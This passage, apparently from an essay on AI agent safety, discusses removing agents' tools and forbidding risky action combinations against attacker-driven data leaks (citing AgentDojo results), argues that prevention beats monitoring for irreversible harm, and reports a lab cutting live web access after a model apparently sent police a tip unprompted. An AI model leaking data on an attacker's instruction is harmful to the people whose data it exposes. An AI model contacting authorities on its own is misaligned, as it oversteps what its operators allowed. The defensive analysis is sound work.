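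For some actions, the designer can avoid having to assign a harm value by removing the agent's ability to take them. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that an agent without a tool for outside communication can't send documents to outsiders, whatever an attacker tells it. The designer can also forbid a dangerous combination, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing someone outside the company. In tests on AgentDojo that assumed an attacker had taken over the model, Muruaga's system cut the success rate of attempted data leaks from between 75% and 100% to zero. In two settings, agents also completed less of their legitimate work, by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points. Muruaga's design still includes a budget for the remaining actions, using harm values that the company assigns in advance.

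Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make a stronger case for removal. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, though the views are their own. They define expected harm as the probability of a harmful action times its severity times how far it spreads. They prove that only prevention works against irreversible harm, assuming that no review can intercept the harmful action in time. Most of the conclusion depends on that assumption, because software that reliably blocks an order before it goes out, as the irreversibility budget is meant to do, also prevents the harm. They also argue that removal keeps working as agents become more capable, while monitoring has to keep improving.

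Bot Mutiny reports that after the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic removed live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. While access is off, a model in these evaluations can't send the police a form, but Anthropic also can't use them to see how it behaves on the live web.
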